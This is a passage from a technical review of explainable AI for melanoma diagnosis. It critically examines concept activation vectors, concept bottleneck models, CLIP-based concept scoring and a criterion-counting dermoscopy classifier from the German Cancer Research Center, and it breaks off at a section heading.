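Ilyosbekov gives concept scores for two lesions. For a correctly classified melanoma, large diameter supported the diagnosis (+5.32), while asymmetry (−2.77), multiple colours (−0.74) and irregular border (−0.33) opposed it. The measured asymmetry was low, which might explain its negative score. But the system found six colours in the lesion, and dermatologists treat variety of colour as a warning sign. For a nevus, large diameter and multiple colours supported the benign diagnosis.

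It is unclear what these numbers measure. Ilyosbekov describes the score as the fraction of inputs on which the concept makes the prediction more confident, but a fraction can't be 5.32 or negative. The numbers also can't be lesion-specific sensitivities as Kim and colleagues define them. MelanomaNet fits its concept directions in the last layer before the output, and a single linear step turns that layer into the class scores. The gradient of the melanoma score is therefore the same for every image, and so is its sensitivity to each concept.

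Ilyosbekov measured classification accuracy and how much of the heat map fell on the lesion and its border. He did not report how accurately the separators detected the concepts or compare them with random directions, and he left user studies for later. He acknowledges that the explanations cannot guarantee that the network's reasoning follows clinical logic.

### What a direction can stand for

A layer can contain information that the diagnosis never uses. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained their own melanoma classifier and fitted directions for the derm7pt criteria and for three possible distractions: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. The directions for the distractions separated images with and without them with 80–90% accuracy, higher than for any medical criterion. Yet according to the TCAV scores, rulers raised the melanoma score in one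 layer and lowered it in another. The network encoded rulers, but the test could not show whether they influenced the diagnosis.

Concepts that occur together also get similar directions. Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial images of coloured shapes, in which only triangles could be red. The network had to find striped triangles, whatever their colour. It recognised all 2,374 of them in the test set, so it probably didn't rely on colour, but "red" still got a high TCAV score because its direction resembled that of "triangle". In their work on concept maps, Lucieri and colleagues found something similar in a network trained to classify gender from photographs of faces. The direction for "sideburns" always located beards in general, and the style of facial hair hardly matters for that task. A melanoma classifier could likewise have one direction for several irregular structures.

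The accuracy of the separators also depends on the comparison images. When Nicolson and colleagues compared images that had a criterion with random images, the separators for medical criteria were only 50–65% accurate. Using images labelled "absent" raised this to 60–75%, but directions with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, often became more similar to each other than to any other direction. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because both separators used the same "absent" images for comparison. If so, both directions may largely represent the presence of visible vessels.

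Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical directions could give meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores looked plausible. The irregular and atypical criteria pushed predictions towards melanoma, often consistently across layers. Lucieri and colleagues' equally plausible results for the competition network also came from derm7pt, so agreement with the textbooks is weak evidence that the directions represent the criteria they are named after. As a partial remedy for related concepts, Kim and colleagues suggest fitting the separator between them, which here would mean separating irregular streaks from regular ones.

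Results also vary by layer. For 23% of the combinations of concept and class in Nicolson and colleagues' artificial images, results from at least a quarter of the layers contradicted those from the rest. The figure was 14% in a network trained on ordinary photographs. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, whereas Lucieri and colleagues reported TCAV scores for only one layer of the competition network.

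Even with good images, the normal of a separator can be the wrong direction for a concept. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Navigating Neural Space* that a separator also uses signals unrelated to the concept if they help it divide the images. Suppose streaks raise only the first of two activations, but bright lighting raises both. The best separator subtracts part of the second activation from the first to cancel out the lighting, so its normal tilts away from the true streak direction. If the melanoma score increases with the second activation alone, the measured sensitivity to streaks is negative when it should be zero.

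Pahde and colleagues instead subtract the average activations of images without the concept from the average of those with it. On skin images with an artificial timestamp added, the resulting direction matched the timestamp's true effect more closely than the ordinary separator did. The separator was still better at detecting the timestamp. ExAID uses one vector both to detect a criterion and to decide whether it supports the diagnosis, but these tasks may need different vectors.

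### Checks against chance

Any two sets of images will produce a direction, even sets chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore refit each direction, typically 500 times, against different random images. They accept a concept only if a t-test shows that its average TCAV score differs from 0.5. Lucieri and colleagues also used a t-test, to compare their 20 fits per criterion with 50 directions fitted to random labels.

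This check is too lenient. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, applied it to concepts that should be irrelevant, such as colour for aprons and texture for sharks, and found every one significant. This happens because a t-test compares averages. For example, 50 random directions might have TCAV scores spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, while 20 fits of a criterion all score close to 0.6. The averages, 0.5 and 0.6, differ significantly, even though about two thirds of the random directions score further from 0.5 than the criterion does.

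Pfau and colleagues instead shuffle the concept labels among the images many times, refit the direction each time, and count how often a shuffled direction scores at least as far from neutral as the real one. After correction for multiple tests, none of the irrelevant concepts passed this permutation test.

They also tested sensitivities for single images, which ExAID needs to decide when to write "despite" in its explanations. They slightly changed the contrast of lymph node images and recorded how much a cancer classifier's output moved. Gradient-based sensitivities ranked the images by this change no better than chance (a rank correlation of −0.09, where 1 is perfect). Taking a step along the concept direction and recomputing the output raised the correlation to 0.85. The result may not carry over to ExAID, which uses only the sign of the sensitivity and has a different task, but nobody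 has shown that ExAID's signs are reliable.

Comparing a direction with random ones can't rule out that it encodes the diagnosis itself. Irregular streaks are more common in melanomas, so a separator for streaks will partly separate melanomas from nevi. Moving along its normal would then raise the melanoma score clearly more than moving in a random direction, even if the network didn't use streaks. Fitting the separator on melanomas alone would largely remove this problem, but only 248 of the 823 derm7pt images are melanomas, which leaves few examples of the rarer criteria.

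## Classifiers that diagnose by way of the criteria

A concept activation vector can show that a network encodes something like irregular streaks, but not whether the diagnosis depends on them. A concept bottleneck model computes the diagnosis from its criterion scores alone, so the diagnosis has to depend on them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design and tested it on knee x-rays and photographs of birds. In the bird task, building the concepts in from the start also let the model predict them more accurately. Linear separators fitted to an ordinary network got about 9% of the birds' attributes wrong, while the bottleneck model got 3% wrong.

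### From image to criteria to diagnosis

Write $x$ for the image, $\hat c$ for the list of criterion scores and $\hat y$ for the diagnosis. The model is two functions applied in a row:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

The function $g$ is usually a convolutional network with one output per criterion. The function $f$ is often a simple weighted sum. The seven-point checklist is an $f$ with weights set by hand, and so is Chanda and colleagues' rule that a melanoma diagnosis needs at least two melanoma criteria.

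Suppose a model has learned four criteria, and $g$ gives a lesion the scores below. All the numbers are invented.

| Criterion | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Irregular streaks | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Regular dots and globules | 0.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |

The contributions add up to 2.3, with most of that coming from the veil. Adding the model's constant of −1 gives 1.3, which the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-1.3})$, converts to a melanoma probability of 0.79.

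A dermatologist sees in the photograph that the "veil" is glare from the lens, so she changes its score from 0.9 to 0. The total drops by 2.7 to −1.4, the probability falls to 0.20, and the diagnosis changes to nevus. Changing the streaks score from 0.1 to 0 instead would have lowered the total by only 0.2 and left the diagnosis the same.

Koh and colleagues call this a test-time intervention. It works because the image affects the diagnosis only through the criteria. Many networks instead predict the criteria and the diagnosis in parallel from the same features, so editing a criterion does not change the diagnosis.

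### Three ways to train the two functions

Each training image $i$ needs a diagnosis $y_i$ and an expert label $c_{ij}$ for each criterion $j$. Let $L_C$ be the penalty for a wrong criterion score and $L_Y$ the penalty for a wrong diagnosis. Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes.

In independent training, each function learns from the experts' labels without reference to the other:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_C\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i), y_i\big)$$

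Here $f$ learns from perfect labels but later has to work with $g$'s imperfect scores. Sequential training removes this mismatch. It trains $g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ actually produces:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x_i)), y_i\big)$$

If $g$ is bad at spotting regression structures, $f$ can learn to give them little weight. Joint training adjusts both functions at once:

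$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the criteria count in training. Suppose the diagnosis penalty for an image is 0.2 and the criterion penalties add up to 1.5. With $\lambda = 1$ the total is 1.7, mostly from errors on the criteria. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the total is 0.215, so training does little to make the output named "streaks" correspond to actual streaks.

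This affects how much a correction helps. Koh and colleagues' x-ray models graded arthritis of the knee from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs. Correcting two of the ten cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But in a joint model trained with $\lambda = 0.01$, replacing the concept scores with the true values made the grades slightly less accurate. The independent model was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections but the most accurate once all ten concepts were correct, as one would expect, since its $f$ was trained on true concept values. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes sequential training as a compromise between independent and joint training, because the concept scores aren't adjusted to improve the diagnosis and $f$ is trained on those imperfect scores.

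Designers also have to choose whether $f$ receives soft scores, such as 0.3 and 0.9, or a plain "absent" or "present". Soft scores contain more information. According to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), rounding them prevents leakage but lowers accuracy.

Koh and colleagues simulated the corrections by copying in labels that mostly came from a single radiologist. A dermatologist's corrections would probably help less. Experts often disagree about dermoscopic criteria, so two dermatologists correcting the model on the same lesion could push it in opposite directions.

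### A bottleneck with eight dermoscopic criteria

Patrício, Neves and Teixeira (2023), in *Coherent Concept-based Explanations in Medical Image*, built a bottleneck model for melanoma using the PH² and derm7pt datasets. The model scores eight criteria: typical and atypical network, regular and irregular streaks, regular and irregular dots and globules, blue-white veil, and regression structures. A standard network produces one feature map per criterion, and the average of each map is that criterion's score. A single linear layer then turns the eight scores into a diagnosis.

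The "coherent" in the title refers to the maps. In earlier concept models, the map for a criterion often highlighted skin outside the lesion. Patrício and colleagues removed the background from each image and added a penalty, adapted from the Dice coefficient, for maps that don't match the lesion's outline. This keeps the highlighted areas inside the lesion. But the penalty compares every map with the same outline of the whole lesion, so it doesn't teach the model where in the lesion a particular criterion, such as globules, appears.

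On derm7pt, the best version classified about 86% of the images correctly, compared with 68% for always answering "nevus". It recognised 97% of the nevi but only 57% of the melanomas, for a balanced accuracy of 77%. On PH² it recognised every melanoma, but the test set had only five.

The printed explanations give each criterion's share of the decision, but they can include criteria the model did not detect. For one correctly diagnosed melanoma, the model detected a typical network, regular streaks, regular dots and globules, and irregular dots and globules. The explanation listed an atypical network, irregular dots and globules, a blue-white veil and regression structures, so only one of its four criteria had been detected. This probably happened because a criterion can score too low to count as present and still contribute to the weighted sum. The listed criteria matched the expert's labels,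 so a dermatologist would have had no reason to notice the discrepancy.

### Converting a finished network

A hospital may already have a classifier it likes and no criterion labels for the images behind it. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, convert such a network by combining concept activation vectors with a new final layer. They fit a direction $v_k$ for each criterion on a separate labelled collection, using 50 pairs of images with and without it. For a new image with activations $a$, the criterion's score is the position along that direction:

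$$\hat c_k = \frac{a \cdot v_k}{\lVert v_k \rVert^2}$$

With the direction (0.8, 0.6), an image at (5, 4) scores 6.4 and an image at (1, 1) scores 1.4. A sparse linear layer, in which training pushes many weights to zero, then computes the diagnosis from the scores.

The result is a new classifier whose weights explain its own diagnoses, which may differ from the original network's. It also inherits any fault in the directions. If the "irregular streaks" vector partly encodes "not a nevus", that information affects the diagnosis but is labelled as streaks.

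Yuksekgonul and colleagues took a network trained on HAM10000 to tell malignant from benign lesions and converted it to diagnose from eight derm7pt criteria. The weights on the criteria looked sensible, with blue-white veil, atypical network and irregular streaks pointing to malignancy. The researchers measured performance by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, where guessing gives 0.5. After the conversion, the AUROC fell from 0.963 to 0.947 on HAM10000 and from 0.821 to 0.736 on other images from the ISIC archive. They describe the converted network as matching the original on both sets, which is hard to accept for the second.

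They can recover most of the loss with a hybrid model that adds a correction computed directly from the activations, which raised the AUROC to 0.962 and 0.801. But the correction also lets the image affect the diagnosis without going through the concept scores, so a dermatologist who sets the veil score to 0 can't be sure that the veil no longer affects the diagnosis. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the same tradeoff, in which the extra connection preserves performance but makes the model less faithful to its bottleneck. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report, however, that in their tests the correction took effect only when the bottleneck's prediction was wrong.

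Daneshjou and colleagues applied the method to SkinCon, their collection of clinical photographs, using the 22 concepts with at least 50 images each. On an independent set of photographs, the bottleneck did at least as well as the original network, with an AUROC of 0.639 against 0.595. This isn't strong evidence that bottlenecks don't reduce performance. The original network was only slightly better than chance on these images, and the bottleneck's new final layer had been fitted to 2,787 photographs from a source that the original network's designers hadn't used in the same way.

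The weights were the more useful finding. Ulcers and visible small vessels pointed to malignancy, as they should. "Scar" had a weight of −0.711, so a scar made the model more likely to call a lesion benign. Scars often come from harmless processes, but skin cancers also grow back beside the scar of an earlier removal, and in those patients the weight makes the model more likely to miss the cancer. Anyone reading the list of weights can see this problem and set the weight for "scar" to zero for every future patient without retraining the network.

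### Scoring the criteria by their names

These methods still need someone to label images with the criteria. Image-text models offer a way around that. CLIP, the best-known one, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and phrases into vectors of the same length. Training on captioned pictures makes the vectors of a picture and its own caption point in similar directions. To score a criterion, one encodes its name and measures the angle between the two vectors with the cosine similarity:

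$$s(x, t) = \frac{x \cdot t}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

Suppose an image has the vector (3, 4), the phrase "blue-white veil" has (4, 3) and "typical pigment network" has (4, −3). The image's similarity to the veil is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and its similarity to the typical network is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. The final layer of a bottleneck can use these scores directly as input.

CLIP learned from general pictures, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues found it less reliable for specialised concepts such as the blue-white veil. MONET ("medical concept retriever") is a version for dermatology that Chanwoo Kim, Su-In Lee and colleagues published in 2024. It was trained on 105,550 image-text pairs from PubMed articles and textbooks, according to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*. A 2024 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, *MONET helps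 paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems*, presents it as a tool for transparency, in contrast to large medical models built for diagnostic performance. Its Hugging Face model card, *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)*, reports that dermatologists checked its concept labels and that it competes with models trained on expert labels. That comparison used models built on clinical photographs, so it is limited evidence of how well MONET recognises dermoscopic criteria.

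Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2023), in *Towards Concept-based Interpretability of Skin Lesion Diagnosis using Vision-Language Models*, adapted CLIP with less training. They left both encoders unchanged and trained one extra layer on top of each. They then multiplied the similarity scores by melanoma weights from an earlier linear model, added the results and compared the sum with a threshold. The adaptation raised the average balanced accuracy of the concept method from 65.4% to 75.4% on derm7pt and from 60.6% to 70.4% on the ISIC 2018 images. Having ChatGPT write longer descriptions of each criterion didn't help. Some of the adapted models needed only 40 to 60 labelled images to match MONET.

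Those labels were diagnoses, though, and did not mark criteria such as streaks. The extra layers learned to move images of melanomas closer to the word "melanoma". The scores for melanoma criteria may have risen partly because the text encoder places the phrases for those criteria close to "melanoma".

A year later, the same group replaced the final layer with a language model in *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2024). An image-text model first scores the concepts. The method then converts the results into a sentence about the lesion's colour, border, dermoscopic patterns and other features, and asks a language model whether the description fits a nevus or a melanoma. A doctor can edit the sentence to correct it. The drawback is that $f$ is now a network with billions of weights instead of a short list of them.

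They report that the best combinations beat a trained concept bottleneck model on all three test sets.

| Balanced accuracy | PH² | derm7pt | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained bottleneck, as reported | 70.14% | 77.56% | 70.83% |
| Two steps, open language model, no examples | 78.07% | 79.10% | 76.00% |
| Two steps, with examples in the prompt | 85.05% | 79.78% | 75.00% |

The lead on derm7pt may not exist, because the sensitivity and specificity that Patrício and colleagues report for the trained bottleneck there (69.31% and 89.50%) average 79.4%, not 77.56%. The examples in the prompt are also a problem for the large gain on PH². The system picks the training images that look most like the new lesion and gives the language model their true diagnoses, so the image has another way to influence the diagnosis without going through the new lesion's criteria.

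Patrício and colleagues then replaced MONET's concept scores with the expert labels. On derm7pt, this raised a medical language model's balanced accuracy from 60.54% to 81.09%, so most of its errors came from misread criteria. A general model improved less, from 67.91% to 72.56%. On HAM10000, the general model reached just 58% even with every concept corrected. Chanda and colleagues' dermatologists knew the diagnoses when they labelled these HAM10000 images, so the corrected concepts may hint at the answer.

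### Concepts from the network, and from a ruler

All of these designs start from a list of concepts that people or a language model wrote in advance, and the list may leave out some that are needed for the classification. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, start from the network's own features. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the classifier's activations from a longer list of numbers, only a few of which can be active at once. Ideally, each number then responds to one recognisable thing.

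GPT-4.1 then receives ten images that strongly activate one of the numbers and ten that don't, and proposes a name for the difference. It labels up to about 1,000 images for the named concept, and De Santis and colleagues train an ordinary sequential bottleneck on the labels. The ISIC 2018 dermoscopy images yielded 73 concepts, at about $0.16 each.

The model reached a balanced accuracy of 70.14% over seven diagnoses, compared with 75.37% for the original network and 64.63% for the best rival bottleneck model. About five concepts accounted for 95% of each decision. Some rivals used concept lists that a language model had written without seeing the images, which included concepts such as "warm to the touch" that a photograph cannot show. In one example, the new model wrongly diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, because it registered the concept of clustered blue-grey nests.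 Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

No dermatologist confirmed the concept names. Some concepts for nevi referred to skin tone, apparently because the example images highlighted the skin around the mole and GPT-4.1 over-interpreted the highlighting. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no systematic way to check whether a bottleneck has learned a concept as intended or through some correlated feature.

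SketchXplain gets its labels from geometry. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, used the naked-eye ABCD criteria, in which D stands for diameter, and computed them from each lesion's outline and colours:

- For asymmetry, they fold the lesion over its long and short axes and measure the area that doesn't overlap.
- For border, they use the perimeter $P$ and area $A$ in $P^2 / 4\pi A$, which is 1 for a circle, 1.27 for a square and higher for a ragged edge.
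- Colour variation is the spread of the red, green and blue values.
- Diameter is that of a circle with the same area, $2\sqrt{A/\pi}$.

A bottleneck trained with these numbers as labels separated melanomas from benign lesions in HAM10000 with 85.8% accuracy and an F1 score of 71.2%. The labels are perfectly consistent, unlike those of any panel of dermatologists. But they capture only what a formula can measure, so a melanoma that is small, round and evenly brown will score low on all four.

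To draw its explanation, SketchXplain then makes a Grad-CAM map for each criterion, extracts lines from the photograph where the maps are bright, and adjusts a set of curves until CLIP gives the drawing and the photograph similar vectors. A ragged border appears as broken scribbles along that edge. Zhang and colleagues state that the drawing goes beyond what the classifier computed and is a plausible rationalisation of it.

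Large models that converse about images apply the concept bottleneck even more loosely. *DermoGPT* (2026) calls its benchmark a "soft" concept bottleneck. The benchmark scores a model's description of the lesion and checks whether the diagnosis is consistent with it, but the model does not have to compute the diagnosis from the description.

### What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

Bottlenecks beat ordinary networks in several of these papers, which would support Rudin's case for interpretable models, but their advantage tends to shrink when the comparison is fair. Patrício and colleagues' coherent model, for instance, scored 85.73% on derm7pt, against 78.96% for the "black box" they compared it with on the same cropped images. But their own architecture scored 85.63% when trained without any of the concept penalties, so the advantage came from something else in the design or the training.

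The comparisons below keep the underlying network and the test images the same. One is from *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2023), which selects concepts written by a language model according to how visible they are.

| Source and test images | Measure | Without concepts | Through concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrício and colleagues, coherent model, derm7pt | Accuracy | 85.63% | 85.73% |
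| *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering*, HAM10000 | Accuracy | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, HAM10000 | AUROC | 0.963 | 0.947 |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, ISIC | AUROC | 0.821 | 0.736 |
| De Santis and colleagues, ISIC 2018 | Balanced accuracy | 75.37% | 70.14% |
| Patrício and colleagues, MONET with a general language model, derm7pt | Balanced accuracy | 71.79% | 67.91% |

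Only the coherent model shows no loss, but its comparison is the weakest, since both versions reduce the image to eight numbers and differ only in whether those numbers must be interpretable. In the last row, MONET did better when it compared the image directly with the words "nevus" and "melanoma" than when it used the criteria. The same happened on PH² and HAM10000. The adapted CLIP models of 2023 did better with concepts, scoring 70.4% on ISIC 2018 compared with 63.2% using disease names, although only the concept method had a threshold tuned for melanoma.

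So predicting through the concepts usually lowers accuracy, often slightly but sometimes by more. On knee x-rays, all three of Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks did slightly better than the ordinary network, but that result probably doesn't transfer to melanoma. Radiologists grade knees by looking for bone spurs and narrowed joints, so the concepts largely determine the right answer. A pathologist diagnoses melanoma from tissue under a microscope, and eight features of the lesion's surface may not be enough to determine the diagnosis. On the birds, where the concepts did leave out some of the needed information, the bottlenecks got the species wrong 20% to 24% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

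Allowing more concepts per decision recovers some of the lost accuracy. De Santis and colleagues' model averaged 71.54% accuracy across settings that allowed between 5 and 30 concepts per decision. But on the bird photographs, they found that with ten or more concepts per decision, a bottleneck trained on random words did about as well as one trained on real concepts, which suggests that much of the recovered accuracy comes from leakage.

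## The dermatologist-like system of the German Cancer Research Center

Tirtha Chanda, Titus Brinker and their colleagues at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg built the system used in the largest clinician study of criterion-based explanations. The first version, published in January 2024, diagnoses a lesion by counting the melanoma criteria it detects, which makes it a concept bottleneck model with a very simple final step. A second version, from 2025, looks similar on screen, but its diagnosis no longer depends on the criteria.

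Chanda and colleagues call the idea behind the system "point and tell". The system names a feature and shows where it is in the lesion, so the dermatologist doesn't have to guess what a highlighted region means.

### DermX, the forerunner

The system extends a network for ordinary photographs of skin disease. For *DermX*, Jalaboi, Faye and colleagues (2022) collected 554 images of acne, psoriasis and four other conditions, none of them skin cancer. Eight dermatologists diagnosed the photographs without knowing the reference diagnosis, named the characteristics that supported their answer, such as plaques or pustules, and outlined them. Jalaboi and colleagues then kept only the characteristics that came with a correct diagnosis. This procedure avoids asking experts to justify an answer they already have, but discards some labels. Chanda and colleagues, by contrast, later told their labellers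 the diagnosis.

DermX predicts ten characteristics and computes the diagnosis from these predictions and a condensed version of the image features. Jalaboi and colleagues added the image features to preserve other relevant information, such as the patient's age or skin tone. The drawback is that nobody can tell from the list how much the characteristics contributed to the diagnosis.

A variant called DermX+ also learns where each characteristic is. During training, it is penalized if its Grad-CAM map for a characteristic differs from the region the dermatologists outlined. Both versions reached an F1 score of 0.79 for the diagnosis, compared with 0.87 for the dermatologists. But the extra training didn't improve the maps, whose F1 score against the dermatologists' regions was 0.39 for DermX and 0.35 for DermX+. The method might do better with more data, since each network had only about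 500 training images. Chanda and colleagues had more than five times as many.

### A count of two

The 2024 system uses a ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, that had already been trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet photographs. Chanda and colleagues retrained it on 2,646 labelled dermoscopic images of 1,460 lesions to predict the criteria on their list. They excluded all images of test-set patients from the training data. Since only about 22% of the lesions were melanomas, they adjusted the sampling so that the classes appeared in more equal numbers during training.

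The diagnosis then follows from a fixed rule. If $M$ is the set of melanoma criteria and $d_j$ is 1 when the network detects criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the system diagnoses melanoma if

$$\sum_{j \in M} d_j \geq 2$$

and nevus otherwise. Suppose a lesion scores 0.82 for grey patterns, 0.55 for thick net-like lines and less than 0.2 for every other melanoma criterion, and suppose a score of 0.5 is enough for detection. The network has detected two melanoma criteria, so the diagnosis is melanoma. If a dermatologist looks at the lesion and finds the lines perfectly ordinary, only one criterion remains and the rule gives nevus.

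Chanda and colleagues chose a threshold of two melanoma criteria because it gave the best trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. A threshold of one would probably have produced too many false alarms. For example, if the network has a 5% chance of wrongly detecting each of the ten melanoma criteria, and the errors are independent, it will find at least one criterion in 40% of nevi that have none, but at least two in only 9%.

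They also point out that the seven-point checklist requires at least two criteria at its original threshold of 3, because no single criterion is worth more than 2 points. The two rules still differ, because any two melanoma criteria are enough for Chanda and colleagues' system, while irregular streaks and irregular blotches together score only 2 on the checklist. Their list also divides some features differently. A melanoma whose only checklist feature is regression scores 1 on the checklist, but its white areas and grey grains could count as two criteria in their system.

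This rule doesn't use the eight nevus criteria. The system diagnoses a nevus whenever it finds fewer than two melanoma criteria, whether or not it has found anything typical of a nevus. The criteria in its explanation therefore determine the diagnosis only for melanomas. When it explains a nevus by the lesion's having only one pattern and one colour, that finding didn't determine the diagnosis.

### Teaching the network where to look

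Training on criterion labels alone would let the network predict "grey patterns" from any part of the image that happens to help. Chanda and colleagues therefore adopted the attention penalty from DermX+. The combined loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L = \lambda_C L_C + \lambda_A L_A, \qquad \lambda_C = 1, \quad \lambda_A = 10$$

The first term, $L_C$, is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong predictions, here applied to the criteria. The second compares maps:

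$$D_{ic} = \frac{2\sum_p A_{ic}(p)\,H_{ic}(p)}{\sum_p A_{ic}(p) + \sum_p H_{ic}(p)}, \qquad L_A = 1 - \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i,c} D_{ic}$$

Here $A_{ic}$ is the network's Grad-CAM map for criterion $c$ in image $i$, $H_{ic}$ is the region the dermatologists drew for that criterion, and $p$ runs over all positions in the image. $D_{ic}$ is the Dice coefficient of the map and the region. The penalty $L_A$ is 1 minus the average of $D_{ic}$ over all $N$ images and $C$ criteria.

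For example, an image might be divided into four quarters, with the left half outlined by the dermatologist for one criterion, thick net-like lines. Early in training, the network's map for this criterion is brightest on the right, and later it is brightest on the left.

| Quarter | Dermatologist's region | Early map | Later map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Lower left | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
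| Upper right | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The early map has 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 inside the region and 1.4 in total, so its Dice coefficient is 2 × 0.2 / (1.4 + 2) = 0.12 and its penalty is 0.88. The later map has 1.2 inside the region, which gives a coefficient of 0.71 and a penalty of 0.29, an improvement of 0.59.

Raising the network's score for the same criterion from 0.5 to 0.9 would also lower the cross-entropy by 0.59. But the attention term has a weight of 10, so if training averages both penalties over the criteria in the same way, moving the map counts ten times as much as raising the score. This strongly pushes the network to attend to the regions that dermatologists look at.

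For criteria that are absent from a lesion, Chanda and colleagues set the target region $H$ to zero everywhere, apparently so that the map would stay dark. The printed formula doesn't achieve this, because when $H$ is zero, the top of the fraction is zero whatever the map looks like. The penalty therefore stays at 1, and the network learns nothing from it. For a lesion with 3 of the 18 criteria, $L_A$ could never fall below 15/18, or 0.83. When they measure overlap elsewhere in the paper, they add a small constant to the top and bottom of the fraction. This would fix the problem, because a darker map would then bring the fraction closer to 1. They may well have used the same constant in training.

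The maps are also coarse. A standard ResNet50 reduces the 224 by 224 pixel images used here to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. The network can learn that the globules are at the lower left edge, but its map can't outline an individual globule.

### What appears on the screen

The system explains each diagnosis with a text and a marked image. The text names the criteria that the network detected, in the wording of the dermatologists' list. It reads "strong evidence of" a criterion if the score is above 0.7, and "some evidence of" it otherwise. When no criterion scores above 0.7, the absence of the word "strong" is meant to warn the dermatologist that the classifier is unsure. In the study with clinicians, 496 of the 1,714 assessments were of images without any strong evidence.

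Networks tend to be overconfident, so Chanda and colleagues first calibrated the scores, aiming for a score of 0.7 to mean that the criterion is present about 70% of the time. They used temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output by a constant before converting it to a probability. For example, a raw output of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Dividing it by 2.5 gives 0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69, just below the 0.7 threshold for "strong evidence". This threshold is less well founded than the calibration. It comes from earlier research in which rejecting scores below 0.7 improved performance, but, as Chanda and colleagues note, those scores were uncalibrated. Calibration also can't correct the labels. A criterion counted as present if at least one labeller, who knew the diagnosis, had ticked it.

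A white polygon on the image shows where the network found each criterion with strong evidence. If no criterion has strong evidence, the system marks only the one with the highest score. For the lesion with grey patterns at 0.82 and thick lines at 0.55, the dermatologist would read about both criteria but see a polygon only for the grey patterns. However, the thick lines need checking more, because they are the more doubtful finding and the diagnosis would have been nevus without them.

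Chanda and colleagues planned the display with two board-certified dermatologists, one of whom had also labelled the entire image set. The dermatologists rejected the usual rainbow-coloured heat map because it covered the lesion. They had to keep switching between the heat map and the original image to check whether the criterion was really there, which they found tedious and unsuitable for diagnosis. Heat maps were designed for developers looking for faults in a network, who don't need to diagnose the lesion underneath. The dermatologists also rejected a version that slightly darkened everything outside the polygon, because it made the rest of the lesion harder to assess.

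The polygon hides differences in importance within the region, and its size depends on a threshold. Chanda and colleagues describe this threshold both as the top 20% of Grad-CAM values and as values of 0.7 or higher, which can give quite different regions. In a 224-by-224 image, the top 20% covers about as much area as a square of 100 by 100 pixels, much more than a few black dots near the edge of a lesion. A cut-off of 0.7 could mark a much smaller area if the map has a narrow peak. Chanda and colleagues consider the polygons unsuitable for the clinic in their current form and suggest letting doctors switch between polygons and heat maps and adjust the threshold themselves.

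### Accuracy of the 2024 version

On test images from the same collection, the system had a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 80% for a plain ResNet50 trained on the same images without criteria. Chanda and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight other networks, and the version with explanations did better in six cases. They also tested a network with a built-in attention mechanism, which reached 79%, and the combination of many networks that had won the 2020 ISIC competition, which reached 81.5%.

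They conclude from these results that they have refuted the supposed trade-off between interpretability and performance. The evidence does make a large loss of accuracy unlikely, but it can't exclude a moderate one. The 95% confidence intervals run from 75.6% to 86.3% for their system and from 74.4% to 85.4% for the plain network. Coin tosses would also produce at least six wins in eight comparisons about 14% of the time, and these comparisons weren't even independent, because they used the same test images.

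Most concept bottlenecks lose some accuracy, and leakage of the diagnosis into the labels may explain why this one didn't. The labellers knew the diagnosis, so the network can learn to predict several melanoma criteria whenever any feature of a lesion suggests malignancy. The rule that two criteria indicate melanoma will then give the right answer. Criteria labelled by dermatologists who didn't know the diagnosis would be a harder test of whether a classifier can be interpretable without losing accuracy.

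### Two outputs instead of one

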